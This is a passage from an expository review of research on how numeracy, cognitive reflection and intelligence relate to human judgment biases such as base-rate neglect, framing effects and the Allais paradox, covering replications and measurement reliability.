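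Toplak and colleagues explain the CRT's unique share by saying that it measures "miserly processing", the habit of accepting whichever answer takes the least effort. Unlike an intelligence test, which measures how much effort people can make, the CRT measures how much they actually make when an easy answer is available.

However, neither intelligence test involved arithmetic, and the researchers did not measure numeracy. Since many of the bias tasks were about probability, some of the predictive power attributed to the CRT may have come from mathematical skill. The working-memory results hint at this, because that test required students to add up spoken digits. When the researchers grouped it with intelligence, the unique share for intelligence rose from 4.2% to 7.4%. The increase could be due to memory, ease with addition, or both.

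In *Individual Differences in Numeracy and Cognitive Reflection*, Liberali, Reyna and colleagues (2012) reported studies from Brazil and the United States. They examined how the CRT, a numeracy test and people's ratings of their own skill with numbers related to fallacies in judging probability. They concluded that the CRT is not just another numeracy scale, and that people's ratings of their own skill don't measure the same thing as the numeracy test.

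They also found that different aspects of numeracy predicted different biases. These aspects included multiplication, reasoning about proportions, monitoring one's own answers, grasping the gist of relative size, and what they call mindless matching, in which people pick an answer because it repeats a number in the question.

The distinction between calculation and gist comes from fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people store both the exact details of a problem and a rough sense of its meaning. The three problems above illustrate why the distinction might matter. People don't need to multiply to see that feminist bank tellers are a subset of bank tellers, while someone with an excellent grasp of proportions could still lose track while working through the medical-test problem. A total numeracy score combines these skills, so it may hide a strong relationship between one skill and one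 bias.

### Intelligence and rationality as broad traits

Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, asked whether avoiding biases is a trait and, if so, whether that trait is just intelligence. They tested 331 people aged 18 to 35 from Georgia Tech and the wider Atlanta community. About half had never been to college, which gave the sample a wider range of ability than most studies of students.

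The bias tasks were seven conjunction problems like the Linda problem, two kinds of base-rate problem and a set of four-card selection problems. Participants also took ten tests of reasoning, working memory and attention control. The researchers estimated latent factors instead of adding up scores. A latent factor represents what a group of tests has in common and leaves out the measurement error specific to each test.

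The rationality factor correlated 0.54 with general intelligence, so the two share about 29% of their variation. A model that treated them as identical fitted the data much worse. Control of attention, the ability to stay on a goal and ignore distractions, correlated 0.49 with rationality and accounted for part of the link between rationality and reasoning ability. That would make sense if overriding a tempting answer takes sustained attention.

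Performance on conjunction problems in particular correlated with ability in this study, although Stanovich and West had found no such link. Avoiding the fallacy correlated 0.39 with Raven's matrices and 0.40 with a number-series completion test. Participants saw both statements on the screen each time, so they could notice the conflict, and their ability varied more than students' does. Both differences should strengthen the correlation.

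Still, most people did badly. On average, they solved 2.33 of the seven conjunction problems, fewer than the 3.5 expected from guessing. *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy*, a study of adults from outside universities, suggests one reason people differ on such problems. More numerate people gave more consistent probabilities, and the researchers warn that whether people commit the conjunction fallacy, which many psychologists treat as a sign of general irrationality, may partly depend on a specific skill with numbers.

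Abler people did worse on one task in the Atlanta study. On base-rate problems like the medical test, the size of the error correlated positively (0.32) with scores on Raven's matrices. In one problem, 1% of the population had skin cancer and a test was right 99.5% of the time, which makes the chance of cancer after a positive result about 67%. Someone who guesses 50% is off by 17 points, while someone who reads carefully and answers with the test's accuracy, 99.5%, is off by more than 32. Using one of the numbers can therefore produce a larger error than using none. It is unclear whether this explains the whole result, since other ways of scoring the task gave similar correlations.

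Stanovich and West found something similar in the 1990s. Bayes' theorem uses both the base rate and the rate of false positives. In two experiments with more than 900 people, intelligence seemed to be associated with considering the rate of false positives relevant, but not with considering the base rate relevant.

Burgoyne and colleagues left the awkward base-rate task out of their rationality factor because it would have made the factor hard to interpret. This was reasonable, but it means 0.54 describes only the tasks on which abler people did better. The factor also depended mainly on the conjunction problems, which shared 74% of their variation with it, compared with 33% for the other base-rate task and 11% for the selection task.

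### Numeracy and four biases

Corser and colleagues focused on numeracy. In their first study, 172 undergraduates took two numeracy tests and did tasks on ratio bias, probability matching and base rates. Most also reported their scores on the ACT, an American college entrance exam. In the second study, 376 students took a different numeracy test and did the die problem, two base-rate problems and a problem about sample size.

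In the sample-size problem, people are asked whether the better of two table tennis players is more likely to win a game to 9 points or a game to 15, or whether the length makes no difference. The longer game favours the better player because luck tends to even out over more points. For example, a player who wins 60% of points has about an 80% chance of winning a game to 9 and an 86% chance of winning a game to 15. Many people answer that the length makes no difference.

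The table shows how strongly ability was associated with good performance in these studies and in Atlanta. The Atlanta rows use Raven's matrices to measure intelligence.

| Task | Study | Correlation with numeracy | Correlation with entrance exam or intelligence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio bias | Corser and colleagues, first study | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Probability matching | Corser and colleagues, first study | 0.35 | 0.38 |
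| Probability matching | Corser and colleagues, second study | 0.53 | – |
| Base rates against a stereotype | Corser and colleagues, first study | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Base rates against a stereotype | Corser and colleagues, second study | 0.19 | – |
| Sample size | Corser and colleagues, second study | 0.21 | – |
| Base rates against a stereotype | Burgoyne and colleagues | – | 0.33 |
| Conjunction fallacy | Burgoyne and colleagues | – | 0.39 |

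Numeracy predicted better performance on all four biases that Corser and colleagues studied. At the end of the ratio-bias task, students chose between a tray with a 10% chance of winning a real candy bar and one with a 9% chance. Among the more numerate half, 73% chose the better tray, but only 52% of the less numerate half did, about what random choice would produce.

High numeracy gave only limited protection, though. When a description fit the smaller group, the more numerate half of the first sample followed the base rate only 35% of the time, compared with 20% for the less numerate half. A typical numerate student knew that 995 out of 1,000 people were lawyers but still decided that Jack, who writes computer programs for fun, was an engineer.

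Numeracy also seems to predict base-rate judgments better than entrance exams do, but there is too little evidence to conclude that mindware matters more than general ability. Only 69 students had both an ACT score and answers to the relevant problems, so the true correlation with ACT scores could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.08 to 0.38, a range that includes the correlation for numeracy.

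In the second study, more numerate students did slightly better both when the description and the base rate conflicted and when they pointed to the same answer (a correlation of 0.19 in each case). When the two agree, there is no bias to resist, so some of numeracy's apparent benefit on these problems may come from reading carefully or taking the survey seriously.

### What response times add

Corser and colleagues also timed the students. Those who took longer did better on ratio bias, as the third question in the framework would suggest, because they had to keep comparing two similar percentages. On the die problem, faster students did better, and numerate students tended to be fast. Someone who understands that each roll is independent of the last can choose red six times without calculating anything. The less numerate students seem to have spent their extra time constructing a plausible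 sequence.

This corrects the idea that able people avoid biases by thinking for longer. Thompson and colleagues similarly found that more able students processed statistics without trying to.

The timing results are less stable than the numeracy results. When Corser and colleagues looked only at the first problem of each type, time no longer predicted success on ratio bias, but it did predict success on base rates. People may change their approach as they work through similar problems, so their average over a series can differ from how they handle the first one.

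### A replication of eleven effects

Sobków, Jurewicz and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Numeracy in Judgment and Decision Making*, tried to reproduce eleven published findings about numeracy in an online study of 209 Polish speakers. They counted a finding as replicated if the effect was statistically significant and in the same direction as the original.

Six of the eleven findings replicated with the original numeracy measures. People with higher numeracy applied decision rules better, knew more about finance, judged risks more consistently, understood medical risks better and more often chose the option with the highest average payoff. The sixth finding concerned preferences for inferior options. Two others, on sunk costs and financial well-being, replicated only with self-rated numeracy. Confidence with numbers may matter for those outcomes, or people who manage their money well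 may conclude they are good with numbers.

The other three findings, on framing, ratings of bets and a diagnostic task like the medical-test problem, did not replicate. In all three, numeracy was supposed to change the size of an effect. A study of 209 people has a good chance of detecting a simple correlation of 0.2 or more, but a much poorer chance of detecting a change in the gap between two conditions. The failures are therefore weak evidence that numeracy makes no difference to these effects.

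The one suggestive result from the diagnostic task was that visual aids improved the answers of people with low numeracy. This would fit the view that such people lack a way of organising the numbers but can use one they are given. However, Sobków and colleagues found this in an exploratory analysis, so it needs a separate test.

### Whether bias tasks are reliable enough

Some psychologists object that a bias task with one or two questions is too crude to correlate with anything, and that null results like those of Stanovich and West therefore reflect poor measurement. *Overemphasized “g”*, a critique of research on intelligence, argues that anyone who wants to separate rationality from intelligence should first show that measures of bias are reliable and correlate with one another, as researchers expect of intelligence tests.

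The objection is sound in principle, because measurement error lowers correlations, as it did between the CRT and the mathematics test in Florence. Suppose that intelligence and resistance to a bias truly correlate at 0.50, but the intelligence test has a reliability of 0.80 and the bias task only 0.25. Researchers can then expect to observe a correlation of 0.50 × √(0.80 × 0.25), or about 0.22, which would usually not be statistically significant in a sample of 60 students.

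Bias tasks are often this unreliable. Berthet (2021) reports in *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* that the 15-task score in the study by Toplak and colleagues had an internal consistency of 0.48, and that two versions of a 13-task score by other researchers had internal consistencies of only 0.37 and 0.23. Correcting for the unreliability of the 15-task score alone would raise its correlation with the CRT from 0.42 to about 0.60.

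Testing people on both versions of a problem can still give an unreliable measure of bias. Researchers measure the bias by subtracting one answer from the other, which removes much of the stable variation between people but keeps the errors in both answers. If each answer has a reliability of 0.80 and the two correlate 0.60, the reliability of the difference is (0.80 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.50.

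Corser and colleagues' data show what can happen when researchers rely on a single question. With nine ratio-bias trials, the correlation with numeracy was 0.40, but with only the first trial it was 0.24. The correlation for base rates fell from 0.27 to 0.10. A standard formula relates the reliability of one question, *ρ*, to the reliability of *n* similar questions:

*nρ* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

If measurement error caused the whole fall on ratio bias, one trial would have a reliability of about 0.28, and nine trials about 0.78. These estimates are rough, since students may also have learned along the way. The fall on base rates is too steep for measurement error alone to explain, but that comparison involved only 88 students.

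The objection is a strong one against any single null result, but it is less convincing as an explanation of the whole pattern, because some single tasks do correlate with ability. Corser and colleagues scored the die problem as right or wrong, and it still correlated 0.53 with numeracy in their second study. Crude measurement therefore can't be the only reason other tasks show no correlation. *Measuring Individual Differences in Decision Biases* points out that the tasks differ so much in format that each needs its own estimate of reliability.

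One research group whose work Berthet reviews measured each of seven biases with many questions. The biases included anchoring, base-rate neglect, sunk costs and outcome bias. Reliability exceeded 0.70 for all of them except hindsight bias, the tendency to think afterwards that one knew the answer all along. Even with these better measures, the biases correlated only moderately with cognitive ability and weakly with one another. Most of what made people consistently prone to a given bias was specific to that bias.

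Kakinohana and Pilati likewise found, among 409 Brazilian adults, that people who were more susceptible to one of four biases were not similarly susceptible to the others. This makes it risky to generalise from a single task to biases as a whole. In *The heuristics-and-biases inventory*, Berthet and de Gardelle (2023) reviewed 108 studies covering 41 biases and found that some biases still lack reliable measures.

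## Risky choices: where numerate people show equal or larger biases

Choices between gambles often have no right answer, because people can reasonably differ in how much risk they want to take. Researchers can still ask whether people give up a lot of money on average by taking or avoiding risk, and whether their choices are consistent with one another.

The usual yardstick is expected value, the average result of a gamble over many repetitions. To find it, multiply each possible outcome *x* by its probability *p* and add up the results:

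expected value = *p*₁*x*₁ + *p*₂*x*₂ + …

A 75% chance of $200 has an expected value of 0.75 × $200 = $150. Someone who prefers a certain $100 has not made an arithmetic mistake, since the first $100 may matter more to them than the second. Expected utility theory, the standard economic account of rational choice, allows for this by replacing each sum of money *x* with *u*(*x*), its value to the person choosing. Under this theory, people can avoid or seek risk, but they must value the same outcomes the same way every time.

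### Evidence that ability protects

Frederick asked people to choose between $100 for certain and a 75% chance of $200, and between losing $100 for certain and a 75% chance of losing $200. Among people with low CRT scores, 19% gambled for the gain, but 54% gambled to avoid the loss. High scorers gambled about equally often, 38% for the gain and 31% to avoid the loss.

Gambling raises the average gain in the first choice from $100 to $150, but it also raises the average loss in the second from $100 to $150. High scorers therefore did better on average in both choices, but they were far from maximising expected value, since 62% of them still took the certain $100. The two choices also involve different outcomes, so gambling on only one of them isn't inconsistent in the way that changing an answer because of wording alone is.

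Peters, Västfjäll and colleagues (2006) tested numeracy directly in four studies in *Numeracy and decision making*. Ellen Peters later described these studies in a review, *Numeracy and the Perception and Communication of Risk*.

In the first study, people rated the exam performance of five psychology students. Some read that one student, Emily, had got 74% of her answers correct, and others that she had got 26% incorrect. Ratings were higher with the positive wording, but the difference was smaller among more numerate people. Controlling for self-reported SAT scores did not change this result. Peters suggests that numerate people readily convert one percentage into the other, so they have both descriptions in mind whichever one they read.

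The second study concerned a psychiatric patient, Mr Jones. Earlier research had found that 41% of forensic psychologists and psychiatrists refused to discharge such a patient when they read that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit a violent act, but only 21% refused when they read that similar patients had a 20% chance of doing so. In the 2006 version, less numerate people also saw the patient as less dangerous when the risk was given as a percentage rather than a count, while more numerate people saw about the same danger in both cases. Peters notes that neither perception is necessarily more accurate.

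The third study tested ratio bias with two bowls of jellybeans, one with 9 winning beans in 100 and the other with 1 in 10. A third of the less numerate chose the worse bowl, compared with 5% of the more numerate.

All three studies suggest that numerate people look past the way someone has presented a number. The fourth study had the opposite result.

### A worse bet that numerate people rate higher

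One group of people rated how attractive they found a 7/36 chance of winning $9, with nothing to lose. Another group rated the same bet with a 29/36 chance of losing 5 cents added. The expected values are

- without the loss: 7/36 × $9 = $1.75
- with the loss: 7/36 × $9 − 29/36 × $0.05 = $1.71.

The second bet is worse whatever a person's attitude to risk, because it never pays more than the first and usually pays less. Yet when Paul Slovic and colleagues first tested these bets, people gave the bet without the loss an average rating of 9.4 out of 20 and the bet with the loss 14.9. Peters and her colleagues found that only numerate people rated the worse bet higher.

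The proposed explanation is that people find it hard to tell whether $9 is a good prize without something to compare it with, but can easily tell that a 7/36 chance of winning is low. A possible loss of 5 cents gives them a comparison that makes $9 look large. More numerate people are more likely to make that comparison, and they reported much warmer feelings about the $9 when the bet included the loss.

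*The loss‐bet paradox* (Peters, Fennema and Tiede, 2018) reviews several experiments that tested other explanations. A loss of 25 cents weakened the effect, whereas a larger loss might have strengthened it if the loss worked by making the bet more exciting. Adding a gain of 5 cents worked about as well as adding a loss of 5 cents. The effect also appeared when people chose between a bet and a fixed sum, so it does not come only from the way they use a rating scale. When people rated both bets side by side, however, they preferred the one without a loss.

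That last result limits how irrational the effect can be, because each person in the main experiment saw only one bet and nobody knowingly rated the worse bet above the better one. The effect still shows how numeracy can mislead. Numerate people did calculate and use the numbers, but they compared $9 with 5 cents, which is easy but doesn't show whether the bet is worth taking.

Experience with money does not seem to prevent this effect. Among 58 accountants who averaged more than 32 years in the job, the ratings averaged 7.4 without the loss and 10.5 with it, a difference just short of statistical significance. These accountants scored 11.2 out of 14 on a numeracy test, well above the general public. The researchers also found the effect among 80 actuaries, who calculate insurance and pension risks, but didn't measure their numeracy.

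### The replication of the four studies

Zhu and Feldman repeated all four of the 2006 studies with 860 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They used a registered report, in which reviewers approve the plan before data collection. This makes it harder for researchers to choose an analysis because they like its result.

Zhu and Feldman first divided people into a more numerate and a less numerate group, as the original researchers had. The more numerate group again showed a smaller framing effect for exam scores, less ratio bias and a larger bets effect. The result for percentages and counts did not replicate in this analysis, but it did when Zhu and Feldman used each person's full numeracy score. Splitting people into two groups discards information because it treats someone just above the dividing line the same as someone with a perfect score.

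The relationships were weak. Numeracy's influence on the framing effect accounted for about 1% of the variation in ratings that other factors left unexplained, and its influence on the bets effect accounted for about 2%. For ratio bias, the association was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. Chambers (2023), in *Assessing the replicability of specific links between numeracy and decision-making*, judged the replication broadly successful, while FORRT's replication database entry, *Numeracy and Decision Making*, lists it as mixed. Both descriptions are fair because the result of one study depends on the analysis. The smaller Polish replication of eleven numeracy findings did not reproduce the results on framing and the bets, but it was much less likely to detect effects of this size.

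Numeracy therefore seems to slightly reduce some biases and slightly increase another. None of the four studies tested how wording affects choices between a certain outcome and a gamble.

### The disease problem

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman devised the best-known problem of that kind. An unusual disease will kill 600 people unless someone acts. One group of participants chooses between two programmes:

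- 200 people saved for certain
- a 1/3 chance that 600 people are saved and a 2/3 chance that no one is.

Another group chooses between:

- 400 people dying for certain
- a 2/3 chance that 600 people die and a 1/3 chance that no one does.

The expected number of survivors is 200 for all four options. The first gamble saves 1/3 × 600 = 200 people on average. In the second, 2/3 × 600 = 400 people die on average, which leaves 200. The two certain options are the same outcome, because if 200 of the 600 people survive, 400 die. Yet most people take the certain option when the problem describes lives saved and gamble when it describes deaths.

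A person who prefers certainty should prefer it under either description, so switching when only the description changes is inconsistent, even though neither choice is wrong by itself. Converting one description into the other takes a single subtraction, so difficulty with arithmetic is very unlikely to explain the switch.

### The Allais paradox

The French economist Maurice Allais published a different test of consistency in 1953, consisting of two choices. The first is between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people choose the certain $1 million in the first but the 10% chance of $5 million in the second.

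To see why these choices conflict, imagine a draw from 100 numbered tickets.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, certain option | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First choice, gamble | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Second choice, safer gamble | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| Second choice, riskier gamble | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

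Tickets 12 to 100 pay $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second, whichever option the person picks. The person's decision only affects the payoffs for tickets 1 to 11, and the options for those tickets are the same in both choices.

The algebra gives the same answer. Writing the sums in millions, a person who takes the certain option must have

*u*(1) > 0.89*u*(1) + 0.10*u*(5) + 0.01*u*(0).

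Subtracting 0.89*u*(1) from both sides and adding 0.89*u*(0) gives

0.11*u*(1) + 0.89*u*(0) > 0.10*u*(5) + 0.90*u*(0),

which means that the person should also prefer the safer gamble in the second choice. No set of values for the three sums can justify the switch.

The riskier option has the higher expected value in both choices. The figures are $1.39 million against $1 million in the first and $500,000 against $110,000 in the second, a difference of $390,000 each time. If numerate people chose by expected value, they would take the riskier option twice and avoid the paradox.

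### More paradoxes among the more numerate

Millroth, Nilsson and Juslin (2019), in *The decision paradoxes motivating Prospect Theory*, tested this with about 1,800 people, using the hypothetical choices on which Kahneman and Tversky had based prospect theory. That theory, an influential account of how people actually choose under risk, holds that people react differently to gains and losses and distort probabilities, giving particular weight to certainty.

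One pair of problems is similar to the Allais paradox but simpler. People choose between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000, then between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. Dividing both probabilities in the first problem by four gives the second, so under expected utility theory anyone who prefers the $3,000 option in one should prefer it in the other. In the original experiment, 20% of people chose the $4,000 option in the first problem and 65% chose it in the second. In the new sample, the figures were 15% and 44%.

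The researchers gave 346 people all 16 problems, followed by the Berlin Numeracy Test. The table shows how often, on average, people made the inconsistent choices that Kahneman and Tversky described. It separates the six paradoxes that prospect theory attributes to distorted probabilities from the three it attributes to different reactions to gains and losses.

| Berlin test score | Probability paradoxes | Gain and loss paradoxes |
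|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 20% |
| 1 | 47% | 27% |
| 2 | 51% | 21% |
| 3 | 52% | 30% |
| 4 | 73% | 17% |

More numerate people showed more of the probability paradoxes, but not more of the other paradoxes. Millroth and colleagues conclude that several of the paradoxes replicated only among highly numerate people. Their figures look more like a gradual rise than a threshold. Only eight people in this sample answered all four numeracy questions correctly, so the 73% for that group is very uncertain. The rise from 38% to about 50% is based on many more people.

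One paradox produced its original majority pattern only among the 37 people in the combined samples who had perfect numeracy scores. In this problem, people first face a 75% chance of being knocked out of a game with nothing. If they survive, they get either $3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of $4,000, and they must choose between these before the game starts. The overall odds are a 25% chance of $3,000 or a 20% chance of $4,000 (0.25 × 0.80), the same as in the problem above. In the original study, Kahneman and Tversky's participants mostly took the $3,000 in the two-stage version and the chance of $4,000 in the plain one.

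### Avoiding the worst outcome

Millroth and colleagues think that many less numerate people were more consistent because they followed a simple, cautious rule: reject the option with the worst possible outcome, and if both options share that outcome, reject the one that makes it more likely. A better understanding of the problems would be a surprising explanation for their consistency.

In the first problem, only the gamble can lead to the worst outcome, getting nothing, so the rule favours the certain $3,000. In the second problem, the 20% gamble pays nothing 80% of the time and the 25% gamble pays nothing 75% of the time, so the rule favours the 25% chance of $3,000. A person who follows the rule makes choices consistent with expected utility theory without weighing the prizes against the odds.

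The lowest scorers on the numeracy test chose the options that this rule recommends in 53% of the pairs, compared with 36% for perfect scorers. The classic inconsistent pattern rose from 24% among the lowest scorers to 41% among perfect scorers. It seems that more numerate people took the certain $3,000 in the first problem but gave up some safety in the second because they noticed that $4,000 is a good deal more than $3,000 and that 20% is close to 25%.

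This kind of consistency can still produce poor choices. Taken literally, the rule would have someone choose $5 for certain over a 99% chance of $5,000. Millroth and colleagues still expect less numerate people to make poorer decisions in the long run. But more numerate people were hardly more likely to follow expected value by taking the riskier option in both problems of a pair. That pattern was the rarest at every level of numeracy, at 8% in the most numerate group and 7% in the least numerate.

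Several findings suggest that careless answering does not explain the results for less numerate people. Their choices were far from random, and they took as long as everyone else. When the researchers swapped the order of the options for some of an additional 199 people, the choices switched position too. This additional sample also repeated the main result. People with the lowest numeracy showed an average of 2.4 of the nine paradoxes, and those with the highest showed 4.8.

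### Accountants and students

In *High in Numeracy, High in Reflection, but Still Irrationally Biased*, Reyna, Roue and colleagues (2025) studied 259 certified public accountants, averaging 11 years in practice, and 648 college students. Accountants ought to resist these effects because they use numbers every day, have to pass mathematical tests to qualify, and learn about expected value and expected utility in their training.

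Each participant answered one problem about gains and one about losses. One was the disease problem, and the other concerned a company facing a $300,000 fine for pollution. In the gain version of the business problem, the company could save $100,000 of the fine for certain or take a 1/3 chance of saving all of it. In the loss version, it could pay $200,000 for certain or take a 2/3 chance of paying the full $300,000. Participants also made both of Allais's choices and took the CRT.

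| People who chose the riskier option | Accountants | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Framing problems, gains | 42% | 30% |
| Framing problems, losses | 78% | 65% |
| Allais, first choice | 55% | 54% |
| Allais, second choice | 85% | 90% |

Accountants took more risks than students in both framing problems, but the wording shifted the two groups' choices by almost the same amount, 36 percentage points for accountants and 35 for students. The framing effect was slightly smaller for the business problem than for the disease problem among both students and accountants, so the accountants' professional knowledge of fines and costs gave them no extra protection.

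The researchers also compared each person's two answers, because group averages can obscure individual choices. Some 49% of the accountants and 42% of the students made the same choice both times, either the sure option or the gamble. Of the accountants who switched, 113 did so in the direction that framing predicts and 20 in the opposite direction. Of the students who switched, 301 did so in the predicted direction and 75 in the opposite direction. If people had switched at random, the two directions would have been about equally common.

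The Allais results were similar. A little over half of each group chose consistently, but 92 accountants showed the classic paradox and only 18 showed its reverse. Among students, 259 showed the paradox and 26 its reverse. Unlike Allais's typical chooser, a small majority in both groups took the gamble over the certain $1 million, which suggests that the gamble's higher expected value influenced their choices somewhat.

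### Framing and cognitive reflection

If wording changes people's choices because they accept their first reaction, it should change the choices of high CRT scorers less. For each CRT score, the table shows how many percentage points more often people chose the riskier option in the loss problem than in the gain problem, and in Allais's second choice than in his first.

| CRT score | Framing, students | Framing, accountants | Allais, students | Allais, accountants |
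|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 33 | 28 | 38 |
| 1 | 38 | 30 | 37 | 37 |
| 2 | 36 | 56 | 42 | 23 |
| 3 | 44 | 25 | 35 | 29 |

Among students, the framing effect was larger at higher CRT scores. Accountants showed no clear trend. The accountants who solved all three CRT problems had the smallest gap, but only about 80 accountants did so, and only about 50 to 60 had each of the other scores. These gaps could easily be 15 points too high or too low. The Allais gap did not reliably change with CRT scores in either group. High scorers were more willing to take the riskier option in both of Allais's choices, as we would expect if they gave more weight to expected value, but the difference between the two choices remained.

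The study is less decisive about numeracy than its title suggests. Reyna and colleagues inferred the accountants' numeracy from their profession instead of testing it. The inference is reasonable, given how well the 58 accountants in the study of the bets did, but without a test the researchers couldn't compare more and less numerate accountants.

The students were also an unusually able comparison group. About a third of each group solved all three CRT problems, and both groups averaged about 1.7, well above the 1.24 in Frederick's data. Since CRT scores depend heavily on numerical ability, the gap in numeracy between the groups may have been small. The experiment shows that able people are susceptible to framing, but it can't rule out that ability makes a difference.

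### A framing problem in the news

*Objective numeracy exacerbates framing effects from decision-making under political risk* (Fitz, Stecuła and colleagues, 2024) covered a wider range of numeracy and found a larger framing effect among numerate people. In May 2023, when the US government had reached its legal debt limit and risked default, 2,813 American adults answered a version of the disease problem about jobs. They had to imagine that raising the limit would affect 6 million jobs. One group chose between preserving 2 million jobs for certain and a 1/3 chance of preserving all 6 million. The other group chose between losing 4 million for certain and a 2/3 chance of losing all 6 million.

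After adjusting for education, political views, personality and other differences, the researchers estimated that 28% of the more numerate half gambled in the gain version and 63% in the loss version, a gap of 35 points. For the less numerate half, the figures were 37% and 56%, a gap of 19 points. Numerate people who enjoy hard thinking were especially likely to gamble in the loss version, whereas less numerate people who enjoy it were less likely to.

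Less numerate people may have been swayed less by the wording because they took in less of the problem. If 46% of them had chosen at random and the rest had chosen exactly like the more numerate, 38% would have gambled in the gain version and 57% in the loss version, within about a point of the actual estimates. Fitz and colleagues had already removed 650 people who failed an attention check, which makes that much random choice less likely, but people can pass such a check and still be confused by a gamble.

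The same explanation fits the students in the accountant study less well. More than half of the students who scored zero on the CRT would have had to choose at random to produce that group's smaller framing effect, and the group would then have gambled more often in both versions than it did.

Not every measure of ability shows this reversal. FORRT's *Memory reflected in our decisions* lists a 2010 study in which people with more working memory showed larger framing effects. Bogdanov, Corbin and colleagues (2023) repeated the study in *Working memory capacity and the risky-choice framing effect* and found no association. Stanovich and West also found that framing was unrelated to SAT scores. It is therefore safer to conclude that ability in general gives no protection than that it comes with more bias.

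### Fuzzy-trace theory

Reyna and her colleagues explain their results with fuzzy-trace theory, in which the gist of a problem has two levels. The simpler level sorts outcomes into categories, such as some or none, and the finer level ranks them as more or less. People register the exact numbers and both levels of gist at once, but prefer to decide using the simplest gist that distinguishes between the options.

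| Choice | Gist of the safer option | Gist of the riskier option | Gist favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, lives saved | Some saved | Some saved or none saved | Safer option |
| Disease, deaths | Some die | Some die or none die | Riskier option |
| Allais, first choice | Some money | Some money or no money | Safer option |
| Allais, second choice | Some money or no money | Some money or no money | Neither |

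In Allais's second choice, both gambles offer some chance of winning money and some chance of winning nothing, so people can't use those categories to choose between them. They rely instead on a finer gist, which is whether one amount is more or less than another. The $5 million prize is clearly more than $1 million, while 10% and 11% are nearly the same, so people choose the riskier gamble.

On this view, people can show a framing effect even when they are careful and good at arithmetic. An accountant can work out that both programmes save 200 people on average, but because the averages are equal, the choice depends on the gist. Fuzzy-trace theorists also hold that reliance on gist grows with experience, so they expect experts to show the effect.

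The theory predicts that if people rely on "some or none", deleting the words about a 2/3 chance of saving no one will remove the framing effect. Under expected utility theory, deleting them shouldn't matter, because that chance adds nothing to the gamble's value. In earlier experiments that Reyna and colleagues cite, people often became indifferent between the options when researchers deleted these words.

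Another test in the 2025 study is weaker. The categories favour the safe option in both the gain problems and Allais's first choice, but the gamble has the higher expected value only in the Allais problem. As predicted, both groups gambled more often in that problem. However, the Allais gamble has a 1% chance of paying nothing, compared with a 2/3 chance in the gain problems, and almost any theory would predict that people accept the smaller risk more readily.

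It is also unclear who relies on gist. Millroth and colleagues suggest that the least numerate people use gist while the more numerate use the exact numbers, whereas Reyna and colleagues say that gist dominates even in experts. Both could be true if everyone uses gist and numerate people also use the numbers. But if gist is used to explain both why novices avoid the worst outcome and why experts switch between frames, researchers need a way to measure it separately from those choices.

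### The dual-process reply

Reyna and colleagues present their findings as evidence against dual-process theories. The findings are evidence against a simple version, which predicts that reflective people will resist every bias. They are weaker evidence against Stanovich and West's framework, in which ability helps only after people notice a conflict.

Participants in this experiment had little chance to notice that the gain and loss framings were equivalent. Each person saw both a gain and a loss problem, but one was about a disease and the other about a fine, so nobody saw the same outcomes described in two ways. Reyna and colleagues acknowledge that this hid the equivalence. Seeing the second problem did not make people more consistent with the first. The instructions to treat each decision separately and "answer based on how you feel at that moment" may also have discouraged checking.

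The Allais problems were easier to connect, and they offer slight support for this reply. When people saw the two gambles first, the share who then chose the gamble over the certain $1 million rose from 51% to 58%. The change was too small to remove the paradox, even though the accountants had presumably learned the relevant theory. To recognise the inconsistency, a person who sees both problems must also spot the 89% chance that the two options share, which is obvious in a table of tickets but easy to miss in the original wording.

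The reply doesn't explain why framing effects were larger among abler people, both for the students and in the debt-limit study. If nobody notices the conflict, ability should make no difference. Dual-process theorists would need to add a further assumption, such as that abler people read the options more closely and so react more strongly to whatever the wording emphasises.

### Whether a framing effect is an error

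Calling these choices irrational assumes that the two descriptions mean the same thing, which some researchers deny. In the disease problem, "200 people saved" does not mention the other 400, and in ordinary speech it can mean that at least 200 will live. Under that reading, the certain option is better than the gamble. "400 people die" can likewise mean that at least 400 will die, which makes the certain option worse. A careful reader who chooses differently under the two descriptions would then be responding sensibly to different information.

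Reyna and colleagues tried to rule this out by telling participants that every number was exact. They also cite earlier work in which people who understood the options as equivalent still showed framing effects. In *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, DeKay (2026) tested the wording in a sample of 1,697 people that closely matched the US population. Of these, 477 chose between options that both stated every possible outcome. The mismatch in the usual wording accounted for part of the framing effect, but some of the effect remained when the descriptions matched.

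DeKay's result also complicates the evidence for fuzzy-trace theory. Deleting the chance that no one is saved removes "none" from the gist, but it also makes the description of the gamble as incomplete as that of the certain option. Either change could reduce the framing effect.

Even when a description is complete, its wording can carry extra information, because speakers choose their words for a reason. A teacher who reports that Emily got 26% of her answers wrong, rather than 74% right, may be hinting that she should have done better. In an experiment the wording is random and carries no such hint, but participants don't know that, and outside the laboratory it would often be wise to take the hint. A numerate person who ignores the wording of an exam result is more consistent but may sometimes miss useful information.

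People's choices in the Allais paradox can be defended on different grounds, because they may regret some losses more than others. Someone who turns down a certain $1 million and ends up with nothing will know that the choice cost them the money. Someone who loses in the second choice would probably have lost anyway. If regret counts as part of the outcome, the two situations differ, and it is consistent to prefer certainty only in the first. Expected utility theory can accommodate this only if people can value things other than the money, and then no pattern of choices between these gambles could prove them irrational.

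## Political data, one's own side and one's own biases

Many people have strong views on whether gun laws reduce crime, whereas few care whether the ball in a test question costs 5 cents or 10. People may judge evidence on a political question more favourably if it supports their own position, which psychologists call myside bias. Numerate people might resist this bias by working out what the evidence shows, or they might be better at finding the answer that suits them. According to the motivated numeracy hypothesis, they use their skill selectively, to reach the conclusions their political group favours.

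### The skin cream and the gun ban

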